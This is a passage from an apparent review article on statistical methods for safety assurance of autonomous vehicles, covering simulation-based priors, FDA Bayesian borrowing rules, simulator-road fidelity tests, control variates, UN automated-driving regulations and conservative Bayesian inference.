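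*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* models a manufacturer that decides each quarter how many tests to run, knowing only the number of tests and hazardous events so far. The manufacturer receives a reward once the probability that its system meets the required rate reaches, say, 95%, and a penalty for every hazardous event. Working backwards from the last quarter gives the best decision for every possible count of tests and events.

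A manufacturer with only one quarter left should almost never test a system whose record is worse than the requirement. Testing would be worthwhile at 95% only if proving the system safe were worth at least 1,800 times the cost of a hazardous event, or about 25,000 times at 99%. With several quarters left, continuing despite a poor record can make sense if the record is short, engineers expect to improve the system, or the prior is strongly favourable. Testing should be most intensive when few events have occurred but the total distance is still too short to prove much.

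The same analysis shows that favourable simulations can increase the amount of testing needed. It builds the prior from an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, by setting $\beta = \mu/\sigma^2$ and $\alpha = \mu\beta$. Let the unit of distance be the 92 million miles in which human drivers cause one death on average, and let $\sigma^2$ be 0.1:

| Prior | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Clean miles needed for 95% |
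|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 275 million |
| Half the human death rate on average | 2.5 | 5 | 49 million |
| 10% below the human death rate on average | 8.1 | 9 | 390 million |

In the last row, the car is slightly safer than human drivers in simulation, yet the company has to drive further than it would without a simulator. This is because the prior concentrates on rates close to the limit, and ruling out those just above it takes many miles without a failure. A company in this position would benefit from withholding its simulation results, so a regulator who accepts favourable results should insist on seeing all of them.

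*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a prior based on real driving to choose a test length. The data come from California's records of disengagements, in which a test driver has to take over, for December 2017 to November 2019, and are mainly Waymo's. One plan covers 1,302 vehicle-days, or about 270,000 miles, and lets the cars pass with up to 21 disengagements. The paper calculates a 76% chance that they pass. If the cars pass, there is an 8.6% chance that they don't meet the requirement, and if they fail, there is a 9.9% chance that they were good enough.

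The 8.6% depends heavily on the prior. Cars exactly at the limit of 0.016 disengagements a day would have about 21 during the test, so they would pass more than half the time. The plan looks safe because the earlier records make such cars seem unlikely. Using hundreds of real disengagements this way is reasonable, but a regulator would want to know how much of the assurance came from the test itself.

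### The rules for borrowing in medicine

Drug companies often have plenty of evidence about adults and very little about children, so medical regulators have had to decide when the adult evidence can support conclusions about children. In January 2026, the FDA announced nonbinding draft guidance on Bayesian methods and asked for comments. According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, its central message is that companies must justify a Bayesian design in detail and can't simply point out that such designs are allowed.

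Borrowing has already contributed to approvals. FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment against recurrent *C. difficile* infection, in 2022, and the main analysis formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product. Supporting analyses of trials in children for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, borrowed data from adults. The reviewers accepted this because the disease works similarly in children and adults, although it progresses differently.

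FDA warns about the problem that appears at $d = 1$ in the mileage example. Without a discount, the adult data would often meet the success criteria by themselves, whatever the children's trial found. The draft describes power priors as simple but static, and notes that people often use methods such as mixtures instead because these borrow less when the two datasets differ. It doesn't prescribe a particular method or discount.

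What it does prescribe is mostly procedure. A company should:

- fix the prior, the discount and the criteria for success before the trial, if possible without knowing the results of the studies it will borrow from;
- list all the relevant evidence, including unfavourable results, and explain why it left any source out;
- simulate how the analysis would behave if the prior turned out to be wrong;
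- state how many patients the prior is worth, and show the results with more and less borrowing.

FDA normally requires that a drug with no effect have at most a 2.5% chance of passing the main test. For trials that borrow outside evidence through a prior, the company and FDA may agree to use the posterior probability that the drug works instead. The draft argues that it makes little sense to judge a prior by assuming that the evidence behind it is irrelevant. That is logical, but the quality of the prior then matters even more, because the 2.5% limit no longer protects patients against a bad one.

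The same rules would improve a claim about a self-driving car. The company in the invented case would have to choose $d$ before the field trial, justify the choice and publish the whole table of bounds. If it chose $d = 0.0255$, where its bound just matches the human rate, it would also have to disclose that 255 million of the 275 million equivalent miles came from the simulator.

But no updating method can make up for a field trial too short to contradict the prior. A drug trial in children measures how each child responds, so it can show that the drug works less well in them than in adults. A car three times as deadly as human drivers, however, would have a 52% chance of driving 20 million miles without a death, and then even a method that discounts the prior when field data conflict with it would detect no conflict. Evidence for discounting the prior by a particular amount has to come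 from events common enough to compare in the simulator and on the road.

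## Can the gap between simulator and road be measured?

Near-misses are common enough to compare between the simulator and the road, since a test car may have several in a few hundred traffic situations. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposed estimating the near-miss rate once from road tests and once from simulation, then checking whether the two estimates agree.

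### Sampling error and bias

Let $\theta^r$ be the true rate on the road and $\theta^s$ the true rate in the simulator, and let $\hat\theta^r$ and $\hat\theta^s$ be the estimates from a limited number of tests. The difference between the estimates has three parts:

$$\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r = (\hat\theta^s - \theta^s) + (\theta^s - \theta^r) + (\theta^r - \hat\theta^r) .$$

The first and last parts are sampling errors, which shrink as the tester runs more simulated and real tests. The middle part is the simulator gap, a bias that only a change to the simulator can reduce.

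An assessor sees only the total. If the estimates differ, the cause may be bias or chance, and if they agree, a bias and a sampling error may have cancelled out. So Zhao and colleagues ask for more than a small observed difference. The assessor chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a small error probability $\alpha$, and the simulator passes if

$$P\left(|\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r| < \epsilon\right) > 1 - \alpha .$$

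They call this property risk estimation fidelity.

### Seventeen near-misses in 500 scenarios

In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios it has 45, a rate of 2.25%. The tolerance is 2 percentage points, and the required probability is 95%.

The estimates differ by only 1.15 points, but the standard deviation of that difference is

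$$\sqrt{\frac{0.034\times 0.966}{500} + \frac{0.0225\times 0.9775}{2000}} \approx 0.0088 ,$$

or 0.88 points. A normal distribution with this spread, centred on 1.15 points, has 83% of its probability within the tolerance. The simulator therefore fails. Zhao and colleagues then try running more simulations, and after that they improve the simulator:

| Simulated scenarios | Near-misses | Difference from the road | Probability of being within 2 points | Result |
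|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45 | 1.15 points | 83% | Fail |
| 4,000 | 102 | 0.85 points | 91% | Fail |
| 2,000, improved simulator | 58 | 0.50 points | just over 95% | Pass |

The second row makes extra simulation look more useful than it is. The probability rose mainly because the invented second batch had a higher near-miss rate. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the simulations would have raised the probability only to 84%, and an unlimited number only to 85%. The 500 road scenarios cause 86% of the variance, and more simulation can't reduce that part. With about 2,100 road scenarios and the same two rates, the original simulator would have passed. A simulator can therefore fail the test simply because the company hasn't tested enough scenarios on the road.

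Once the simulator has passed, Zhao and colleagues run it for 50,000 scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the simulator. The tolerance still allows the road rate to be 2 percentage points higher or lower, so it could be anywhere from 0.8% to 4.8%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower interval, 1.8% to 5.0%. To learn more about the road from the simulator, the company would need a much smaller tolerance and much more driving to show that the simulator met it.

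Adjusting a simulator until it passes is also risky, because the simulator may end up matching the chance features of one small road sample. In the example, the improved version is checked against the same 17 near-misses as the original. The final check should use road scenarios that were not used in the adjustments.

### A simulator can pass by missing every serious failure

Suppose one scenario in 100,000 ends in a serious crash. A sample of 500 road scenarios then has a 99.5% chance of containing no serious crashes. A simulator in which cars never crash would match that crash-free sample exactly, and the formula above would give a sampling error of zero.

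Zhao and colleagues warn that the test may certify a simulator whose errors happen to match those of a small road sample. They therefore treat a failed test as good evidence of a problem with the simulator or the sample, but not a passed test as proof that the simulator is faithful. To argue that it is faithful, they would combine the test results with evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development, using a Bayesian argument that they leave to future work. They would also repeat the test as road data accumulate after release.

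The test also penalises errors in both directions equally. A simulator that produces crashes that would never happen on the road gives engineers unnecessary work, but one that omits a real hazard can get people killed. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing the test to reflect this difference. Suppose the simulator had produced 91 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios, making its rate 1.15 percentage points too high instead of too low. It would have an 82% chance of failing the existing test. It would have a chance above 99.9% of passing a one-sided test, which would only limit how far the simulated rate may fall below the road rate.

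Even a one-sided test can fail to detect missed hazards if false alarms offset them. If a simulator failed to reproduce 10 of the 17 real near-misses but produced 10 spurious ones in other scenarios, its overall rate would still be exactly right. Detecting these errors requires comparing the results scenario by scenario.

### Running the same scene on the road and in the simulator

In a paired test, the car drives through a scene on the road, then engineers rebuild that scene in the simulator and run the same software through it. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, used such pairs to estimate more precisely how a car performs on the road.

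Suppose they want to know how close the car comes to other vehicles on average. They have $n$ scenes with both a road result $F_i$ and a simulated result $G_i$, and $k$ further scenes with only a simulated result $G'_j$. The average of the $n$ road results is imprecise, partly because those scenes may have been easier or harder than usual. The simulator can help to detect this. If the simulated car kept a greater distance in the paired scenes than in the others, the paired scenes were probably easy, and the road average should come down. The estimator makes that correction:

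$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j .$$

Statisticians call $G$ a control variate. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. If all the scenes come from the same distribution, the two terms containing $\beta$ cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is biased. For example, a simulator that always adds two metres to the distance would add the same amount to both terms.

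The best $\beta$ is the one that minimises the variance, which is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(F) - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\right] + \frac{\beta^2}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(G) .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)} ,$$

and putting this back into the variance leaves

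$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right) ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the road and simulated results. The factor in front of the bracket is the variance from road tests alone. With no correlation, the simulations contribute nothing. With a perfect correlation, the bracket shrinks to $n/(k+n)$, as if the car had driven all the simulated scenes on the road.

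At intersections, Luo and colleagues had 138 paired scenes and 781 that were only simulated. Simulated and real values for the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of about 0.99, and adding the extra simulations reduced the variance of the estimated average by 83%. Reaching the same precision with road tests alone would have taken 807 scenes, so each extra simulated scene was worth about 0.86 of a real one. This discount factor came from the data instead of the assessor's judgement. The correction also lowered the estimated average distance by 9%, because the paired scenes had been easier than the rest. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 extra simulations, the variance fell by 70%.

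The correlation isn't always so high. Luo and colleagues also tried to use a simulator in which other drivers follow fixed paths to predict the results of one that needs more computing, in which they react to the car. One measure was how often the car came within a second of a collision. At intersections, the correlation between the two simulators on this measure was only 0.43. With 565 pairs and 1,320 fixed-path simulations, the formula reduces the variance by 13%. This measure is closer to an actual crash than the average distance is, so the weak correlation matters more for safety.

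For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations hardly changed the variance. Luo and colleagues then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which reduced the variance by about 6%. They say the same reduction without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but their calculation seems to leave out the real tests used to train the model. If those are counted, a 6% reduction is equivalent to adding about 12 real tests to the original 200.

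### Prediction-powered inference

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, took a similar approach to robot arms. Their method, prediction-powered inference, combines a small set of reliable measurements with a large set of predictions. Astronomers, for instance, can use it to combine a few galaxies that people have classified with many that a computer has. Here the simulator supplies the predictions. If $Y_i$ is the score in a real trial, $f_i$ the score in the matching simulation and $f'_j$ the score in one of $N$ additional simulations, the simplest version of the estimate is

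$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right) .$$

This is the average simulated score plus the average error of the simulator in the paired trials. It is the same as the control-variate estimator with $\beta = 1$. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n} .$$

More simulation reduces only the first term. The second depends on how much the simulator's errors vary, and unless it is smaller than $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$, the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, the second term is small enough only when the correlation between them is above 0.5.

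A control variate with the best $\beta$ can reduce variance whenever simulated and real results are correlated, but the tester has to estimate $\beta$ and the variance from the pairs. Badithela and colleagues object that with few pairs the estimated variance may be too small, so a 90% interval may contain the true average less than 90% of the time. In their experiments, which used a second simulator in place of the real world, this problem seemed to get worse as they added simulations. Their own intervals are valid for any number of trials, provided that the paired and additional tests come from the same distribution. They met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones.

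The robot had to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. It received a score between 0 and 1, with credit for getting part of the way. Badithela and colleagues tested two control programs, one trained only to pick up a tomato and the other a general model, π0, that they had trained further on seven objects. Each comparison used 60 paired trials.

| Program | Correlation | Real trials saved |
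|---|---|---|
| Trained on a tomato | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | none |

These savings are useful but modest. For the program trained on a tomato, 700 additional simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. With π0 and four starting positions, Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulations by reusing objects, but their best method stopped improving within the first 5,000.

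The last row is the most relevant to safety. The robot did worse from the fourth starting position in both reality and simulation, which presumably produced much of the correlation. When Badithela and colleagues left that position out, the robot's overall success rate was higher and the simulator could no longer predict the remaining differences. A good self-driving car succeeds far more consistently than this robot did, so there is even less variation for a simulator to predict.

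### Why pairs don't solve the rare-event problem

Both methods estimate averages, and they have worked on continuous measures such as distance and partial scores. To estimate a failure rate, one would set $F_i$ to 1 if the car fails on the road and 0 if it doesn't. If the car fails in none of the paired road tests, every $F_i$ is zero, and the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by the standard deviation of $F_i$, which is also zero. If the simulator shows some failures in the paired scenes, the fitted $\beta$ is zero, and the control-variate method estimates a failure rate of zero with a margin of error of zero.

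A cautious analysis avoids that mistake but gets no help from the simulator. Every road failure either also occurs in the matching simulation or doesn't, so

$$\theta^r \le \theta^s + P(\text{failure on the road but not in simulation}) .$$

Suppose a company has 1,000 pairs without a road failure, and enough simulations to know that $\theta^s$ is one in a million. By the rule of three, the last term could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The bound on the road failure rate is therefore 3.001 in 1,000, while the 1,000 road tests alone would have given a bound of 3 in 1,000.

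If the company waited for enough road failures to measure the correlation, it would do the driving that simulation was meant to avoid. If a simulator has the correct overall failure rate and reproduces a fraction $c$ of the road failures, the correlation is approximately $c$ when failures are rare. Even unlimited simulation then reduces the road testing needed by only a fraction $c^2$. Reproducing half the failures cuts the driving by a quarter. To cut it by nine tenths, the simulator would have to reproduce about 95% of the failures. Showing this with 95% confidence would take at least 59 road failures, all of which the simulator reproduced. If the failures are deaths and the car is as deadly as human drivers, 59 of them would take 5.4 billion miles.

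Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only average performance, and that measuring rare extremes is a separate and critical part of validation. Paired tests are still worth running because they can show that a simulator gets distances or near-misses wrong, which would be a strong reason not to trust it on crashes. But a simulator that does well on these tests may still be unreliable on crashes. For example, it could reproduce following distances on dry roads almost perfectly and be badly wrong about braking on ice.

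### Hazards that the simulator doesn't contain

A paired test can only cover scenes the car has already encountered. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that unexpected situations on real roads may have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a very large number of kinds that are each extremely rare but together make up much of the risk. If so, developers who fix each surprise as it comes up will make little progress.

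Suppose a car meets something its developers didn't foresee once every 10,000 miles. There could be 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 miles, or 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. In either case, the car meets about 100 surprises in a million miles, and the developers add every kind they have seen to the simulator. If there are 10 kinds, they will almost certainly have found them all, but if there are 100,000, they will have found only about 100, and 99.9% of future surprises will be kinds the simulator still lacks.

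The road record can show which of these cases is closer to the truth. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a method that can be used here. It estimates the rate of new kinds of surprise by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance driven. With 100,000 kinds, nearly all the 100 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the method would correctly predict a new kind about every 10,000 miles. With 10 kinds, each would have occurred about ten times, and the predicted rate would be close to zero.

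One can measure part of what a simulator is missing, but the result depends on how finely one sorts surprises into kinds, and it covers only surprises that somebody noticed. It also doesn't show how dangerous the missing kinds are. Most surprises are probably harmless, and a kind that causes a death once per billion miles is unlikely to appear in a million miles of driving.

### What the UN rules require

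In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved its first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must make sure their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. The rules consist of a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicle approval and is still pending. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

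The criteria mainly concern documentation. Elliot London summarised the draft global regulation in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, written for rFpro, a company that sells driving simulators. Under the draft, manufacturers must state each simulator's suitable uses, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also estimate its numerical error and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum accuracy and requires only that the simulator's quality be proportionate to the risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the authorities then judge whether the evidence is suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

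The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), American carmakers' trade association, complained that the draft's section on simulators was extremely prescriptive, even covering the qualifications of individual staff, but gave no benchmark for sufficient validation. The second complaint seems justified. A manufacturer could report that its simulator produces a third fewer near-misses than occur on the road and explain why, and the authority would have no figure to compare this with. Regulators could set a tolerance for near-misses or following distances and require paired tests to check it. They couldn't sensibly set one for the death rate, since nobody could show before release that a simulator met it.

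Regulation No. 185 deals with missing hazards by requiring tests to cover the conditions the car can reasonably be expected to face. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs. Manufacturers have to explain their coverage metrics and targets, and assessors check whether the simulated, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety claims. This should expose obvious omissions, but it can't reveal conditions that nobody foresaw. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a manufacturer can test every item on its list and still not know the failure rate.

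In November, the UN forum received draft guidance on applying the regulations, including the parts on test environments (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The guidance could make the criteria more specific, but the regulations were never meant to depend on a pass mark. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Of these, only monitoring can eventually measure the simulator gap for serious failures.

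## What can be claimed when only part of the prior can be defended?

Before release, nobody can measure how often a simulator misses a fatal crash, so an assessor can't defend a complete prior for a car's death rate. But they may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal". Conservative Bayesian inference starts from that statement alone. Many priors are consistent with it, and the assessor reports the conclusion from the one least favourable to the car.

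The method grew out of a problem with Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In the early 1990s, its emergency shutdown software was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted that. Part of the reasoning was that someone fairly confident of the stronger figure can treat the weaker one as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, asked whether this reasoning is ever justified.

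Before any testing, a partial prior rarely supports a useful claim. To treat 1 in 1,000 as the probability of failure, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true probability is below 1 in 10,000, because in the worst case the remaining doubt is about a system that always fails. Even a few tests without a failure help a lot, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000 must allow for a failure probability of about 1 in 95 before testing, but only 1 in 1,750 after 50 tests without a failure.

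### Why the worst prior has only two points

Zhao and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to self-driving cars and to tests in which some failures occur. Let $\epsilon$ be the engineering goal for the death rate, $t$ the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets it, and $p$ the higher rate that the company wants to claim as a bound. The assessor assigns a total probability of $t$ to rates up to $\epsilon$ and $1-t$ to higher rates, but does not specify how the probability is spread within each range.

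Suppose the car drives $n$ miles without a death. The least favourable way to spread the probability follows from three observations:

1. Any probability between $\epsilon$ and $p$ would support the claim, so the worst prior has none there and puts all of $1-t$ above $p$.
2. Among cars that are worse than $p$, those only just worse are the most likely to have a clean run. The worst prior therefore puts $1-t$ immediately above $p$, where the clean run does least to rule it out.
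3. Among cars that meet the goal, those that only just meet it are the least likely to have a clean run, so $t$ goes exactly at $\epsilon$.

Spreading the probability over a range can't make the result worse, because the average likelihood over a range equals the likelihood at some point within it.

The two-point prior represents the worst case that the assessor's original statement allows. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that it isn't the assessor's actual belief. The assessor believes only the original statement, not that just two death rates are possible.

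### How many miles the belief saves

With only two candidate rates, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods. To reach a posterior confidence of $c$, the car needs

$$\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{e^{-pn}} = \frac{c}{1-c} .$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the distance gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-t)}{(1-c)\,t} .$$

Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, so $\epsilon$ is 0.0109 deaths per 100 million miles. The company wants to claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, which makes $p$ 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They report the results for prior confidences of 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the others:

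| Prior confidence in the goal, $t$ | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 30% | 351 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 70% | 194 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Without a prior, the rule of three requires 275 million miles, so the stated belief reduces the required driving only if $t$ is above about one half. The threshold is higher for a less ambitious goal. If the company aimed only for a car twice as safe as human drivers, it would need a prior confidence of at least 81% to save any miles, because a car that just meets that goal is harder to distinguish from one that just misses the claim.

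At $t = 0.95$ the company has its 95% confidence before the car has driven anywhere, so the claim rests entirely on the prior. The 69 million miles at $t = 0.9$ add little evidence. They raise the odds that the claim is true from 9:1 to 19:1, and a car with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death.

The company can never use this method to claim a bound below its stated goal $\epsilon$, however far the car drives without a death, because all the favourable probability might lie exactly at $\epsilon$. Bounds just above $\epsilon$ also require many miles. At $t = 0.9$, a bound less than a third above $\epsilon$ takes more miles than the rule of three requires.

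Bishop and colleagues admit that this is too conservative, since most experts would take an extremely long clean record as evidence of an extremely low failure rate. They suggest that the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults. They think this is easier to defend for simple, thoroughly checked software than a belief in a tiny but non-zero failure rate. In one example, the expert is 90% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000. After 1,000 clean tests, the worst-case failure probability is about 1 in 1,900. If the expert is instead 90% confident that the system has no faults, the worst-case probability falls to about 1 in 26,000.

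### What one death does to the claim

A death changes which prior is worst. Among cars that meet the goal, the safest are now the ones that fit the record least well, so the worst prior moves $t$ from $\epsilon$ down to the lowest rate it allows. Zhao and colleagues set this floor, $p_l$, at one death per $10^{15}$ miles, on the grounds that even perfect software can't prevent every tyre or engine failure. The distance needed after one death becomes approximately

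$$n = \frac{1}{p-p_l}\left[\ln\frac{p}{p_l} + \ln\frac{c\,(1-t)}{(1-c)\,t}\right] .$$

They apply this to a bound of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, again with 95% confidence:

| Method | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|
| "Classical" figure in the paper | 243 million |
| Jeffreys' prior | 948 million |
| Flat prior | 1.15 billion |
| Conservative method, $t = 0.9$ | 3.88 billion |

The "classical" figure is wrong for this claim. It equals $1/p$, the distance over which a car exactly at the bound causes one death on average. Such a car has a 74% chance of causing at most one death over that distance, so the record would give only 26% confidence. The exact Poisson test requires 1.15 billion miles, as does the flat prior.

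The mistake seems to come from Kalra and Paddock's bell-curve formula. For a car with 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, that formula requires a test of 243 million miles, with one expected death. But the test is meant to show that the car's death rate is below the human rate of 1.09, which is a much weaker claim than a bound of 0.412.

About 95% of the 3.88 billion miles comes from the term that contains the assumed floor, because the first logarithm in the formula is 15.2 and the second is 0.75. A floor of one death per $10^{12}$ miles would reduce the requirement to 2.2 billion miles. The original floor seems far too low, since it amounts to one death in more than 300 years of all American driving.

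Showing that a system matches human drivers takes 69 million miles without a death, or 1.56 billion miles with one death. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that blames the death on bad luck and asks to continue testing. If it had just completed its 69 million miles, it would have to drive almost 1.5 billion more without another death.

With many deaths, the method becomes implausibly pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after 43 deaths, supporting a bound of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles would take 78.9 billion miles. A car at that bound would cause about 688 deaths over that distance, so 43 deaths over a much shorter distance should be enough to support the bound. The method requires so many miles because the worst prior contains only the floor and the bound, and neither rate fits a record of 43 deaths.

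Salako and Muhammad find an even more extreme result for the probability that software will handle its next tasks without failing. If the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into only two ranges, a single past failure reduces the worst-case probability of success to zero, however many successes there have been. They argue that this isn't too conservative, because the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. That is a fair defence, but one stated belief still isn't enough once failures have occurred. As the assessor states more beliefs, the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference.

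### The worst prior depends on the question

The worst prior depends on which quantity the assessor wants to bound. Suppose the car has driven 10 million miles without a death, and the assessor, again with 90% confidence in the goal, wants the highest expected death rate consistent with that belief. The worst prior here puts the remaining 10% at about 10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives an expected rate of 0.40 deaths per 100 million miles. The prior that was worst for the confidence bound would give only 0.11.

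The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the assessor used the prior with 10 deaths per 100 million miles to judge whether the car is as safe as human drivers, they would report 96% confidence after 10 million miles, when the correct worst case is 91%. Driving without a death rules out a very deadly car much faster than a slightly deadly one, so this prior gives higher confidence even though its deadlier bad car makes it look more pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn that errors of this kind always make the result too optimistic.

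Missing detail in the failure records can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its next manoeuvre or to intervene. The monitor's log may record a mistake without showing whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They find that analysing such records in a way that seems cautious can still produce dangerously optimistic claims.

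### Is the prior confidence just a judgement?

The obvious objection is that $t$ is someone's opinion. Raising it from 90% to 95% removes the need for any road test, and no field trial of practical length could show which figure was right.

A complete prior contains the same judgement and many others, most of which the assessor never consciously made. Suppose an assessor starts from a flat prior and counts 21 billion clean simulated miles as if they were real. This gives a 90% probability that the car meets the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. But it also gives a probability of only 1 in $10^{100}$ that the car is deadlier than human drivers. Few people who accepted the first figure would defend the second. The conservative method keeps the 90% and assumes that the entire remaining 10% could be the probability that the car is slightly deadlier than human drivers.

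Using a flat prior without any simulation amounts to assuming that nearly all cars that miss the safety goal are extremely deadly. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely for the chance of a death in each mile, the probability that the car meets its goal is only about 1 in 9 billion. Yet 275 million miles without a death are enough to show that it matches human drivers, because even a short run without deaths rules out the extremely deadly cars. An assessor who gave the goal the same tiny probability, but assumed nothing about how deadly a car that misses it would be, would need 2.4 billion miles.

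Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper shows that software that runs on demand also needs much more testing when only part of the prior is kept. With a flat prior, it takes 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three broad ranges, the number rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. The lower figure therefore depends mostly on the flat prior's detailed shape, for which nobody had any evidence.

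The conservative method still requires judgement, but reduces it to a number that a regulator can see and challenge. It doesn't address the other assumptions, including that software has a constant chance of failing, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) dispute in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They give the example of a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

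The conservative method would also have missed that failure, because it updates the prior with the same model of failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extend the method to tests whose results depend on one another. According to Salako and Muhammad, this work shows that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions considerably. If the car changes or operates in a new city, the method needs a further extension, in which the assessor also states how confident they are that the change made things no worse.

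### What could justify 90% confidence?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simulation, checks on simple safety systems inside the car, or the record of similar products. Each of these sources has problems when the goal is about one death in 9 billion miles.

Even if every simulated mile counted as a real one, matching the 21 billion clean miles in the example above would take 21 billion simulated miles, about twice what Waymo had simulated by 2020. If each counted as a hundredth of a real mile, it would take 2.1 trillion.

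But the main obstacle is doubt about the simulator, not the amount of simulation. Taken at face value, 21 billion clean simulated miles would already prove that the car is safer than human drivers, with no need for a road test. The only good reason to keep a 10% doubt is that the simulator might be wrong, so $t$ measures confidence in the simulator. If an assessor thinks there is a 15% chance that the simulator understates danger enough for the car to miss its goal, $t$ can't exceed 85% however long the simulation runs. The car would then need 112 million clean miles on the road instead of 69 million. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2011 that cheaper simulation doesn't remove such doubts.

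Comparisons with the road cannot settle them either, because they would probably not reveal a hazard that kills someone once in a billion miles. That hazard alone would make the car miss its goal by a factor of nine.

Safety systems inside the car are more promising in one respect, because a backup that only has to bring the car to a safe stop can be much simpler than the driving software. It may not need machine learning, so engineers can check it by conventional methods. Someone might reasonably be 90% confident that such a program has no faults. That confidence doesn't extend to the whole car, because the backup also has to recognise when to stop, and stopping isn't always safe.

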